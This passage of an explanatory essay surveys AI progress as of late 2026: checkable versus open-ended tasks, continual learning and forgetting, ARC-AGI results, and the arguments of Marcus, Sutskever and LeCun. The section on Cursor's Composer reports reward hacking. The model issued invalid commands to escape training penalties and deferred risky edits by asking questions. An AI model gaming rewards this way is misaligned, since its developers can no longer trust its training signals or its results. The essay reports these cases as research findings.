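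They are also awkward for Sutton because they rely on human knowledge. According to the number theorist Filippo Nuccio, whom Torres cites, the argument for the Riemann hypothesis draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. Claude could learn those ideas from text because people had developed them and written them down. AlphaGo Zero could rediscover Go strategy from the rules because every game produced a winner after a few hundred moves at most. A system that began with only the axioms of mathematics would have to invent centuries' worth of concepts before it could earn a reward on a problem like this one. Perhaps Silver's superlearner will do that eventually, but for now the best evidence from mathematics favours starting with human knowledge.

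### Beyond checkable tasks

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz, expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including improving AI. Much human work has no definite test. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly and call it transformative, but they see a "growing chasm" between its performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones.

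There are signs of this gap within mathematics. Torres reports that written versions of Alpöge's proof ran to more than 250,000 pages, which is why he released only the code. A proof checker can reward a valid argument but can't measure whether a reader would learn anything from it. The number of lines is easy to measure, and Sernau's team soon cut it by more than 99%, but producing a clear explanation is taking longer.

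A checker can also approve a proof that differs from the one people read. In September, OpenAI's internal model proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can "blow up" and give a fluid infinite speed, as Scientific American reported. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen examined the written argument and the Lean proof and, according to Torres, showed that the two don't correspond. The Lean proof still establishes its theorem, but it doesn't show that the written argument is correct.

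Outside mathematics, writing is an obvious example of a task without a test. In *AI #196*, Mowshowitz (2026) calls AI systems "remarkably bad at it", the same week he celebrated the Riemann proof.

There is also a modest example of the transfer that Sutton told Patel he wasn't seeing anywhere. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested more than 20 models and found that most of those that had improved at mathematics hadn't improved much elsewhere. But when they trained a single model on mathematics alone in two ways, reinforcement learning also improved its performance in other subjects, while supervised training on worked solutions often made that performance worse.

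Developers can also make open-ended tasks easier to check. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) scored medical answers against a list of specific requirements, such as telling the patient when to seek urgent care, instead of having a language model give each answer a single overall mark. Models trained on these lists gave better answers than models trained on overall marks. But a model can learn to satisfy the list without becoming more helpful, which is the risk DeepSeek wanted to avoid.

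AI can sometimes criticise work that no program can check. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. One expert had already spent months on the manuscript, but Torres recounts that readers using AI models told Vakil about problems in it within about eight hours.

The most useful evidence comes from paid work, where a customer's opinion matters more than an automatic test. On the freelance projects of the Remote Labor Index, the best agent's success rate rose more than sixfold in nine months. METR, a group that tests AI systems, also finds progress on tasks that are hard to score. Agents are therefore improving quickly at open-ended work, though from a low level, and the gap between open-ended and checkable work could still be growing if they are improving faster at checkable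 work. In July 2026, a few weeks before Anthropic announced the new bound on the zeros of the zeta function, the best agent still failed about five in six freelance projects.

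## Whether a deployed model can keep learning

A freelancer who gets a project wrong can usually do better on the next job for the same client, but a language model with fixed weights will do better only if the lesson is somewhere in its input. Sutton and Patel both consider this a serious limitation, though they disagree about how to overcome it. The missing ability is continual learning, which *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024) defines as learning step by step from a stream of data that keeps changing. People do this naturally, but neural networks tend to forget what they already know as they learn new things, and after long training they can also lose the ability to learn.

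### Forgetting and loss of plasticity

Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of old skills when a network trains on new material. The two-weight network from the generalisation example, which multiplies each input by its weight and adds the results, shows how it happens. In its old task, both inputs were 1 and the correct output was 2, and gradient descent settled on weights of 1 and 1. In the new task, the inputs are 1 and 0 and the correct output is 3. Since the second input is 0, changing w₂ doesn't affect the error, so gradient descent only raises w₁ from 1 to 3. The network now gets the new task right, but on the old one it gives 3 + 1 = 4 instead of 2.

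Weights of 3 and −1 would have solved both tasks, and gradient descent finds them if training alternates between the two examples. When training uses only the new example, the error contains no information about the old task. Developers can avoid the problem by training on the old and new data together, but this is expensive and slow for a large model, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*.

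Loss of plasticity is a network's gradual loss of the ability to learn anything new, whether or not it remembers the old tasks. Many networks consist of units that add up their weighted inputs and output zero if the sum is negative. A long run of training can shift a unit's weights so far that the sum is negative for every input. Slightly changing those weights then has no effect on the error, so the slope is zero and gradient descent stops adjusting them. The network can no longer use this unit, which is called dead.

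### Two thousand image tasks

The best-known evidence that modern networks lose plasticity comes from Sutton's group. *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024) used ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, to create tasks that each involved telling two categories apart, such as cats and houses. A thousand categories give about half a million pairs, so the researchers could keep setting new tasks that were no harder on average than the first ones. They trained the same network on one task after another, resetting only the weights in its output layer between tasks. For each task, the network went through 1,200 small pictures 250 times and was then tested on 200 new ones.

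On early tasks the networks classified up to 88% of the test pictures correctly. By the 2,000th task they were close to the level of a linear network, which has no layers between input and output, and some were below it. The step size affected when the decline began, but none of the step sizes prevented it.

Dohare and colleagues then used a different set of pictures and added categories five at a time, up to 100. They compared the network with one trained from scratch on the same categories. The earlier training helped at first, but after 40 categories it lowered accuracy, and by the end the network's accuracy was 5% lower than that of the one trained from scratch.

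In the most striking failure, a simulated robot shaped roughly like an ant learned to walk using PPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that AI companies have also used to train language models on human preferences. Even when the floor stayed the same, the robot improved for about 3 million steps and then got worse, and after 20 million steps it failed every time. This decline can happen in an unchanging environment because a reinforcement learner's own behaviour keeps changing the data it learns from.

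Many of the networks' units had gone dormant or become nearly identical. Rupam Mahmood, one of the researchers, told their institute, Amii, that up to 90% of a network's units can die this way.

Their remedy, continual backpropagation, keeps the usual gradient descent but also gives every unit a usefulness score:

usefulness = running average of (size of the unit's output × total size of its outgoing weights)

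Now and then the algorithm picks the unit with the lowest score and gives it new random incoming weights. It sets the outgoing weights to zero, so the replacement doesn't disturb what the network already does. A new unit would then have the lowest score, so the algorithm protects it from replacement for a while. In one layer of 512 units, it replaced only about one unit every 200 updates, but that was enough to prevent the decline as the set of categories grew. The algorithm also did best on the pairs of photographs, and it kept the robot walking when combined with a small penalty on large weights.

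Dohare and colleagues' results only partly support their conclusion that gradient descent is not enough and that lasting learning needs a random component. On the pairs of photographs, adding the penalty on large weights to ordinary backprop kept the network improving for at least 5,000 tasks without random resets. The case for randomness is stronger on the other two tests. The network that learned 100 categories lost plasticity despite such a penalty, and the robot's weights became so small under a penalty alone that it couldn't commit to a good way of walking.

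### Larger models and Sutton's cure

These networks were tiny by today's standards, and repeating the experiments on large language models would have cost too much. *Training Language Models That Can Continue to Learn* (Han, Bordt and colleagues, 2026) looked for a milder version of the problem in language models. It found that stronger weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at every step, made models better at learning from later training. The model with the smallest error at the end of pretraining was not always the best one after further training. This fits the earlier result about penalties on large weights, and suggests that developers can improve plasticity with a setting they already have.

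A 2026 essay, *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, goes further and argues that the old problems shrink as models grow, because larger networks have less interference between tasks. It argues that if either problem were severe, the usual way of building a chatbot wouldn't work, since it puts one network through several quite different stages of training. This argument is good for a handful of stages but weaker for thousands of updates, since Dohare and colleagues also expect little or no loss of plasticity over a small number of tasks.

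Sutton told Sequoia Capital in 2026 that catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backprop. The 2024 experiments are not evidence for this, because they didn't test forgetting. In the experiment with pairs of photographs, the researchers never returned to old tasks. In the experiment with a growing set of categories, they kept training on the old categories specifically so that forgetting would not be a factor.

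Lecture slides from the University of Alberta give some of the reasoning behind the claim. They attribute forgetting to interfering signals from changing data, and point out that methods that search for good solutions, such as artificial evolution, avoid it. Continual backprop adds a little search to gradient descent by trying out random units and keeping the useful ones. The new units could store new knowledge, but gradient descent would still adjust the old ones, and in the two-weight example the damage came from changing a weight that the old task needed. The cure would also have to protect such weights. Separate step sizes for each weight, which Oak Lab is working on, might do that if the weights that matter for old tasks ended up with small step sizes.

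If the world is far more complex than any agent, as Sutton believes, an agent of fixed size can't keep everything it learns, even with a perfect learning method, and the difficulty is choosing what to forget.

### Context, notes and stored memories

For now, developers of language models mostly leave the weights unchanged and put new information into the context window, the text a model can take in at once. This works well. A model can follow an instruction after reading it once, whereas teaching it by changing the weights usually takes many examples.

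The drawback is that the context window fills up. In *Continual learning and the post monolith AI era* (2026), O'Neill and Partridge of Baseten, a company that trains and runs models for businesses, explain that a language model stores a set of numbers for every token it has read, so its memory use grows with the text. If a model stores 0.3 megabytes per token and its weights take up 140 gigabytes, the stored numbers will take up more memory than the weights after about 470,000 tokens, roughly the length of four novels. Each user also needs a separate store. When the window is full, most systems have the model write a summary and start again from that.

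Some systems also let a model write notes and look them up in later conversations. Notes work well for facts and procedures, such as a client's preferred format, but less well for skills that are hard to put into words, such as the biologist's ability to recognise a macrophage on her own laboratory's slides. A folder of labelled slides might help if the model can learn to recognise the cells from examples in its context.

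Cartridges are notes in a more compact form than text. A model works through prompts about some material, and gradient descent adjusts a small set of stored numbers that the model can later read in place of the original material. The model's weights don't change, so it can't forget what it has already learned. The founders of the start-up Engram want to train a team's knowledge into the weights instead. In Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*, they imagine a world in which everyone has a model that is always training.

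### Retraining on use

Cursor, which makes a programming tool, already updates the weights of its Composer model with data from its users. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes the process. The company collects billions of tokens of interactions, turns users' reactions into rewards, and adjusts all the model's weights. It then tests whether the new version has got worse at anything important, and releases it if it passes. The whole cycle takes about five hours.

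In comparisons with live users, the updates to Composer 1.5 made its edits 2.28% more likely to stay in the user's code, made dissatisfied replies 3.13% less likely, and cut waiting times by 10.3%. These improvements are modest, but they came from learning from real consequences, as Silver and Sutton had called for.

Composer also learned to exploit the rewards. The engineers had been throwing out examples in which the model issued an invalid command, so it learned to issue one when it was likely to fail a task. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking questions, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Jackson and colleagues noticed both behaviors and changed the rewards.

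This process teaches Composer what programmers want on average. One user's correction has very little influence among billions of tokens, and the model may not retain it the next day. Cursor is exploring versions for particular organisations, which would be closer to how an employee learns.

### Changing the weights while reading

Test-time training updates some of the weights while the model is in use. In one design, the model keeps training to predict the next token of whatever it is reading, so it stores the content of a long document in its weights instead of in a store that grows as it reads. During the original training, the developers choose starting weights that will work well after such updates. O'Neill and Partridge note that the method is worse at finding one exact detail in a long text because it compresses what it reads.

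Google's Titans updates a separate memory network as it reads, with larger changes when the text is surprising. It also carries some of the surprise forward, so that it can record what comes just after an unexpected event, and lets old memories fade. If the weights are reset for each new document, the simplest arrangement when a model serves many users, both designs work more like a better context window than like lasting learning.

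Google's Nested Learning, from 2025, builds on Titans. A network has several parts that update at different rates, instead of one fast memory and one fixed set of weights. The slow parts can stay stable while the fast ones learn new information. In its announcement, quoted by the forum commenter tim333, Google said it hoped to "mitigate or even completely avoid" catastrophic forgetting. O'Neill and Partridge are sceptical because someone has to choose how many rates to use and how fast each should be, though they concede that it might be a solution.

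Another option is to add new parts and leave the old ones untouched. Papailiopoulos (2026), in *Weight-Space Micromachines*, had AI agents write small modules, such as a calculator or a mistake detector, and attach them to a frozen language model with 0.6 billion weights. Each module stays off until it is needed, so the model otherwise behaves exactly as before. The modules raised the model's score on a set of hard reasoning problems from 41% to 55%, and on a test of following instructions from 13% to 35%. This approach avoids forgetting, but the model is very small, and an agent had to work out what each module should do, whereas a worker learns many things that nobody would think to build a module for.

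### Why small updates add up

In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (September 2026), Patel discussed these problems with John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines; Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of Zyphra; and Charlie O'Neill of Baseten.

张 reports in *我们距离RSI还有多远？* ("How far are we from RSI?") that, according to O'Neill, a model begins to lose its general abilities after a company has made several hundred small updates to it for one customer or one task. This loss could go unnoticed. If each update reduced some unrelated skill by 0.2%, a test comparing each version with the one before would hardly show the change, but after 300 updates, or about two months at one every five hours, the skill would be down by 45%.

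O'Neill says this happens with both supervised training and on-policy distillation, in which the model writes its own answers and learns from a teacher model's assessment of them. Seven months earlier, he and Partridge were more hopeful about distillation because it avoids much of the drift that supervised training causes. Both positions can hold if distillation only slows the forgetting.

A model forgets less when it learns new tasks through reinforcement learning than through supervised training. O'Neill and Partridge cite an experiment in which researchers trained a model on seven tasks in a row. Supervised training caused significant forgetting, while reinforcement learning preserved the earlier skills almost entirely. *RL's Razor* (2025) finds less forgetting with reinforcement learning even when both methods reach the same accuracy on a new task. Its explanation is that the amount of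 forgetting depends on how far the model's probabilities have moved from where they started.

Suppose a model answers a question correctly with wording A 60% of the time, correctly with wording B 1% of the time, and incorrectly the other 39%. Supervised training on examples that all use B would push B towards 100%. Reinforcement learning rewards both wordings, so the model could keep them in roughly the same proportion and end up with 98% A and 2% B. In either case, it would be right every time. But the KL divergence from the original model, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ, would be about 4.6 after the supervised training and 0.5 after the reinforcement learning.

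Staying close to the original model also limits what a deployed model can learn, and O'Neill said reinforcement updates add little new knowledge. If a client's account has a six-digit code, a model that has never seen the code will guess it about once in a million attempts, so there is almost never a success to reinforce, whereas a supervised example contains the code. It therefore makes sense for a deployed assistant to keep facts like this in notes and use reinforcement learning for habits and skills.

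Millidge described a conflict between plasticity and stability. He said that if companies keep training the same base model, it eventually stops improving, so they end up training a new one. A model may take a while to reach that point, since Cursor built both Composer 2 and Composer 2.5 on the same base, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

The three expected the release cycle to shrink from months to weeks, then days and finally hours, and thought continual learning would then be solved. A user would find it hard to tell an hourly update that reliably included yesterday's lessons from continual learning. But a company can't reach hourly releases just by training new base models more often. If training a base model takes three months, finishing a new one every hour would take about 2,000 times as many chips. The hourly versions would have to be small updates to an existing model, and such updates cause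 forgetting. A mixed schedule looks more practical, with small updates for a few months and then a new base model trained on the old and new data together. The small updates would then only need to work until the next base model.

### A new architecture or better workarounds

In Patel's summary of Sutton's position, language models can't learn on the job, so however large they become, researchers will need a new architecture that can. That architecture would not need a separate training phase. The evidence on plasticity doesn't show that a new architecture is necessary. Dohare and colleagues say the problem is not intrinsic to deep learning, and they fixed it with a small change to the training rule. Forgetting is a better argument for a new architecture, because the reliable remedy is still to train on the old data again.

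O'Neill and Partridge agree that nobody has a way for one general model to keep learning everything without forgetting, but they conclude that companies should use thousands of specialised models, with another model to send each request to the right one. They argue that continual learning gets harder the more a model has to know, and a model that handles only insurance claims has little other knowledge to lose. Baseten, which sells the means to run such models, would benefit from this approach, but the reasoning is plausible. People specialise too, and a surgeon who is learning a new technique doesn't have to keep up with tax law. Human-level AI, as usually defined, doesn't require a single network to do all the work. The weakness of the approach is that knowledge from one field is often useful in another, and separate models can't easily share it.

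They also distinguish between improving at a fixed task and learning to be an employee. They consider the first essentially solved, because a company can collect thousands of examples and retrain. An employee has a much wider range of duties, which nobody can list in advance, and may hear an instruction once and have to follow it for years. The context window works well for single instructions and retraining works well for large amounts of data, but neither suits a skill that someone builds over months from a few dozen corrections.

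How much that matters depends on how far the lessons of one job apply to others. Patel reports Millidge's suggestion that specialised agents could go out to work and bring what they learn back to a shared model, which would combine it in batches. Patel expects diminishing returns, because the first thousand AI consultants would learn a great deal but the millionth might see nothing important that the others had missed. If so, a shared model could learn most of a profession fairly quickly with today's methods. But tasks peculiar to one workplace, like reading one laboratory's slides, teach an agent little that is useful to anyone else. Each agent would still have to learn those tasks on its own, from very few examples, and remember them.

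## The ARC-AGI tests and the case for adding symbolic reasoning

François Chollet thinks intelligence consists of learning unfamiliar tasks from very few examples. He and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus have argued for years that deep networks fit patterns well but cope badly with anything new, and that AI also needs explicit programs or rules. Chollet built a test, ARC-AGI, to measure this weakness. Deep networks did poorly on it for five years, but by late 2026 the best language models had almost perfect scores on three successive versions, partly by writing down their own symbols and rules.

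### Chollet's definition and a sample puzzle

Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. Skill by itself is a poor measure, because developers can buy it with built-in knowledge or unlimited practice. AlphaZero plays superb chess, but only after 44 million games. If two systems start out with similar knowledge and get the same amount of practice at tasks nobody prepared them for, the one that ends up more skilled is the more intelligent. Very roughly, for systems that reach the same level of skill,

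intelligence = average over many tasks of [difficulty of generalising / (prior knowledge + experience)]

where the difficulty depends on how far the final test differs from the practice.

Chollet's test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), consists of puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle has about three examples of an input grid and its output grid. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new input, getting every cell right. The puzzles require no language or schooling, only ideas that some psychologists think people are born with, such as that objects persist.

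Here is a simple puzzle of this kind. In the first example, a row has a red square in column 1 and a blue square in column 6, and the red square moves to column 5. In the second example, a column has a red square in row 1 and a blue square in row 5, and the red square moves to row 4. The new grid has a row with a red square in column 8 and a blue square in column 3. Most people would move the red square to column 4, because in the examples it seems to move towards the blue square until they touch. But the rule "move right or down until something is in the way" also fits both examples, and it would send the red square to the right-hand edge.

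A computer can treat this as a search for a short program: find the red square, find the blue one, and step towards it until they touch. A library of 100 basic operations allows a trillion possible six-step programs, far too many to try for every puzzle. If a neural network could narrow each step to the five most promising operations, only 15,625 programs would be left. Chollet has described this combination, program search guided by deep learning, as the best path to human-level AI.

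### From grids to games

The winner of the first public contest, in 2020, solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles by brute-force search through combinations of hand-written operations, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Chollet co-founded the foundation, which now runs the tests under the name ARC-AGI. Making language models larger hardly helped, with GPT-3 scoring 0% and GPT-4o scoring 5% in 2024. Deep learning first did well in the 2024 contest, where test-time training on the examples in each puzzle raised the best score to 53.5%.

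The next jump came in December 2024, when OpenAI's o3, a language model that reasons at length before it answers, scored 75.7% with six attempts at each puzzle and 87.5% with 1,024. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) puts the cost per puzzle at about $26 for the first score and $4,560 for the second, compared with about $5 for a person. OpenAI had also trained o3 on three-quarters of the public practice puzzles, so it is unclear how much of the jump came from the extra reasoning at answer time.

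Chollet called o3 a breakthrough and took it as proof that enlarging GPT-4 would never have been enough. He guessed that o3 was searching through possible chains of reasoning, which acted as programs written in ordinary language. He saw two weaknesses in this method. Nobody can run such a program to check it, and he thought the model had to learn from reasoning people had written out. DeepSeek's R1-Zero soon weakened the second objection by learning to reason at length without worked solutions. Defenders of deep learning could also answer that o3 was still a deep network.

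ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the grids but combined several rules in one puzzle, so people needed about five minutes instead of 30 seconds. The winner of that year's contest scored 24% at 20 cents a puzzle, using test-time training and a small language model trained on artificial puzzles. A company called Poetiq did better by running Google's Gemini 3 Pro in a loop that proposed a solution, checked it against the examples and revised it. ARC Prize (2025) found that the loop raised the model's score from 31% to 54% and its cost from $0.81 to about $31 a puzzle.

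The foundation also suspects that training on similar puzzles raised the scores on both grid tests. A developer can have a model invent puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning, millions of times. During one test, Gemini 3's reasoning correctly matched the number 3 to green, although its instructions did not mention the colours. This is good evidence that the model was trained on ARC puzzles, but not that it had memorised the hidden test puzzles.

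ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the grids with simple video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells and has a few controls, but gets no instructions and isn't told the goal. The score for each level depends on how many actions the player takes:

score = (actions by a typical successful person / actions by the AI)²

An AI that takes twice as many actions as the person scores 25%. The testers stop it at five times as many, so an AI that finished every level just within that limit would score 4%. When the test came out, the best model scored 0.5%, which means the models finished almost none of the levels.

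AI models nearly solved this version in less than six months. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July, and The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that the model translated some games into algebra. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%. It generally learned the games faster than people did. On 96% of the levels, it used fewer actions than the median person who finished the level, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The foundation says it had expected people to stay ahead on this measure.

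Astra's 99.9% run cost about $19,000, or roughly $340 for each of 55 games, while the human testers received about $13 per game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they finished. The score also depended on the software around the model. In the standard setup, where the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write, Astra scored 62.7% at best. It scored 99.9% in a setup that also preserves its hidden reasoning between moves. OpenAI complained about the standard setup in July, when GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, as The Decoder reported, and the foundation now publishes both results. The standard setup is better for comparing companies' models, but the other seems fairer for comparing a model with people, who don't lose their train of thought after every move.

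| Version | Solver's task | People | Early AI scores | Best AI scores by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | Find a rule from a few grids | At least one of three testers solved each puzzle | 20% (2020) | 98.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) | Combine several rules | Testers could solve every puzzle | 24% in the contest, 54% with Poetiq's loop (2025) | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) | Learn a game without instructions | At least two of ten testers finished each game | 0.5% (March 2026) | 100%, or 81.2% in the standard setup |

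The late-2026 figures come from ARC Prize's *Results*, except the 81.2%, which Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) attributes to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The human results show that every task can be solved by some people, not that a typical person would score 100%.

High scores no longer require a very large model either. Contest entries must run offline on limited hardware, and Faisal reports that the 2026 winner, Yi-Chia Chen, scored 91.25% on hidden ARC-AGI-2 puzzles.

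The foundation doesn't call Astra human-level. The foundation's games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. Chollet has said that human-level AI will have arrived when nobody can devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises a related worry, that such a test may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle and not general intelligence. This worry used to be a reason to discount AI's low scores, and it is now equally a reason to discount the high ones. The foundation plans a fourth version for early 2027 that will require new ideas. Most people don't find it easy to have new ideas, so this version may no longer fit Chollet's criterion.

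### Marcus's case for built-in symbols

Marcus's doubts about neural networks are older than modern deep learning. In *The Algebraic Mind* (2001), he discussed a network that learns to copy binary numbers but is trained only on even ones, so the last digit is always 0. Given 0111, it tends to output 0110. During training the input to the weight for the last digit is always 0, so gradient descent never changes that weight. A person who sees 0100 copied as 0100 and 1010 as 1010 will conclude that the output always equals the input.

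That conclusion relies on a variable, a symbol that can stand for anything, and a rule that applies to the variable in every case, including new ones. Marcus thinks minds need variables and rules from the start. In *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (2018), he listed ten limits of deep learning, including that it needed too much data, transferred poorly to new situations, couldn't distinguish causes from correlations, and gave answers people couldn't fully trust. He wanted to keep deep learning but combine it with symbolic systems, which store explicit facts and apply rules to them.

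Today's language models can copy a string of digits they have never seen. They apply the same weights at every position in a text, so what they learn about copying in one place is available everywhere else. Their designers built in that sharing, which gives Marcus's view some support. But the designers didn't build in a rule for copying or variables of the kind Marcus describes, and the models learned to behave as if they had both.

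### Systems that both sides claim

A neurosymbolic system combines a neural network with a part that manipulates symbols by exact rules. One example is Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry, which Trinh, Wu and colleagues introduced in *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (2024). Its symbolic engine starts with the facts given in a problem and applies rules of geometry until it reaches the conclusion or runs out of new facts. If it runs out, a language model suggests an addition to the diagram, and the engine runs again.

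Suppose the task is to prove that a triangle ABC with equal sides AB and AC also has equal angles at B and C. The network might suggest marking D, the midpoint of BC. The engine can then deduce that triangles ABD and ACD have three matching sides, so their angles match too. The network is useful for picking promising points to add, because there are endless options and no rule for telling which will help. The engine ensures that every step is valid.

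On 30 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, the engine alone solved 14, and the engine and network together solved 25. Marcus can point out that people wrote the engine's rules, while supporters of deep learning can say that the network supplied the inventive step. Both sides can argue the same way about AlphaProof, whose network proposes proof steps for a proof checker to test, and about any language model that writes a Python program and runs it. People designed Python, with its variables and exact rules, but the network learned to use it from examples and practice.

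ARC results are good evidence that combining symbolic and neural methods works. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger built a solver without a neural network. It scored 13.3% on public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, at a tiny fraction of a cent per puzzle. Together, it and the neural system that had won the 2025 contest with 24% scored 31.5% on the contest leaderboard. Case and Danger don't want the field to return to purely symbolic AI.

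In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (July 2026), Zeng, Wang and colleagues had language models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what had happened so far, and use it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13% to 95%. The gain is less impressive than it looks because the public games are easier than the hidden ones, and the team reran low-scoring games at a higher setting and kept the better result. The foundation had also found that such software can work on some games and fail completely on others. With one research team's setup, an older Claude model went from 0% to 97% on one game and stayed at 0% on another.

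But the approach also did well on games that developers couldn't see. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes agents that run on an open language model and keep files of confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts. The agents scored 75.6% on the ARC-AGI-3 contest's public leaderboard without changing any weights during the games. Frieder credits many small choices in design and training, not any single component.

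Astra is the most interesting case because the foundation's main tests gave it no programming tools. It invented a shorthand for its notes, in which one line might record the turn, the player's position and direction, and what the player was carrying. *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026) calls it "*extraordinarily* vindicating" to see an OpenAI product build symbolic models of the world.

He is right that symbols are useful, and many people in the field were too dismissive of them. His stronger claim was that designers have to build the symbols in. Astra may be evidence against that, if it learned to write its shorthand the way it learned everything else. Nobody outside OpenAI can be sure, because the company hasn't explained how Astra works and the model could be using hidden tools. Results in mathematics also suggest that symbols don't have to be built in. In July 2025, language models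 reached the gold-medal standard at the Olympiad by writing proofs in ordinary language, without a symbolic engine or a proof checker.

### How Marcus's predictions have done

Marcus's best-known forecast is the title of a March 2022 essay, *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*. It was wrong as a claim about deep learning. GPT-4 came out a year later, and in 2026 language models solved open problems, which would have sounded absurd in 2022. The forecast holds up better as a claim about pretraining alone. As late as March 2026, the foundation reported that pretrained models still did poorly on the original 2019 puzzles when they answered without reasoning first.

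Two months after that essay, he offered to bet Elon Musk that human-level AI wouldn't arrive by 2029, and listed five things AI still wouldn't be able to do. One was to turn arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check. Models have since written computer-checked versions of proofs far harder than most in that literature, so this prediction has all but failed with three years left. Another was to work as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen, and that prediction looks more likely to hold.

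His complaints about reliability have held up. In September 2026 he wrote that the key question about Astra's symbolic models was how robust they were, and that he expected plenty of trouble with open-ended real-world tasks. That fits the results on the freelance projects, most of which the best agent was still failing in July. His 2018 complaint that deep learning needs too much data has also held up, and one of the people who did most to make deep learning successful now supports it.

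### Sutskever and the data a child needs

Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 and co-founded Safe Superintelligence. He told Patel in November 2025 that models generalise "dramatically worse than people", which he considered the most fundamental problem in AI. He was trying to explain why models did so well on tests yet made silly mistakes in ordinary use, such as bringing back an earlier bug while fixing another.

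He compared two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours, memorises every technique and becomes one of the best in the world. The other practises for 100 hours and also does well. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career. He said models are like the first student, only more so, because developers collect every programming problem they can find and then generate more.

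Sutskever concluded that the field had to go back to research. He said researchers spent 2012 to 2020 looking for ideas and 2020 to 2025 scaling up one recipe, and that another hundredfold increase in scale would make a difference but wouldn't transform everything. Like Sutton, he criticises how models generalise, but he doesn't conclude that learning from text was a mistake. Progress over the following year was faster than his argument might suggest. It may have come from the old recipe or from new ideas that the companies have kept secret.

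A child who hears 20,000 words a day will have heard about 95 million by the age of 13. Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 11 trillion words, which is more than 100,000 times as many.

This overstates the difference in learning ability, because the model also learns dozens of languages and a good deal of law and chemistry. Children also learn from what they see and touch, although blind children learn to talk too. In the 2023 BabyLM challenge, which limited training to 100 million words, the best small models beat some models trained on trillions of words on language tests. Small networks can also learn ARC puzzles from little data. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained one from scratch on about a thousand puzzles in an hour and a half. Gradient descent can evidently learn from modest data when the subject is narrow enough.

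The usual reply to Sutskever is that evolution gives children a head start, as Karpathy says it does for zebras. Sutskever accepts this for seeing and moving, which our ancestors had to do well to survive. But he thinks it poorly explains how people learn mathematics or programming, which are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them. *On the Measure of Intelligence* supports him. In it, Chollet argues that evolution can only record features of the world that stay the same for a very long time, and that people share most of what it has recorded with other primates.

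The numbers also fit Patel's point that evolution must mostly have supplied a way of learning. The 3 billion letters of human DNA would fit in 750 megabytes, while Llama 3's training text would fill about 60 terabytes. The evolutionary reply may therefore be correct without solving Sutskever's problem. It would explain where people got a better way of learning, but AI developers would still have to find one.

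Astra's results, nine months after the interview, complicate the claim that models generalise much worse than people. In games that were new to it, the model usually needed less experience than a person did. A network can apparently need an enormous amount of training data and still learn quickly afterwards from what it reads and does, at least in a game that a person can finish in ten minutes. A company only has to pay for the training data once, so needing so much of it may not matter much in subjects that people have already written a great deal about. It matters more for things that nobody has written down, such as how a wet glass feels when it starts to slip out of your hand.

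## Yann LeCun's case for learned world models

LeCun's central objection to language models is that people have knowledge they never write down. In a March 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*), he compares a language model's data with a child's. The training text of a large model was then about 2 × 10¹³ bytes, which would take a person 170,000 years to read. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the optic nerve carries 20 megabytes a second, the child has taken in about 10¹⁵ bytes, or 50 times as much.

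LeCun's better argument is that people rarely write down what everyone learned as a baby. His argument from counting bytes isn't very convincing, because much of what reaches the eye is useless detail. He would keep deep learning and learning by prediction, but have networks predict what happens in video instead of what comes next in a text. He left Meta in November 2025 and founded AMI Labs to work on this. According to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026), he still thought in July 2026 that language models were a dead end.

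### How JEPA works

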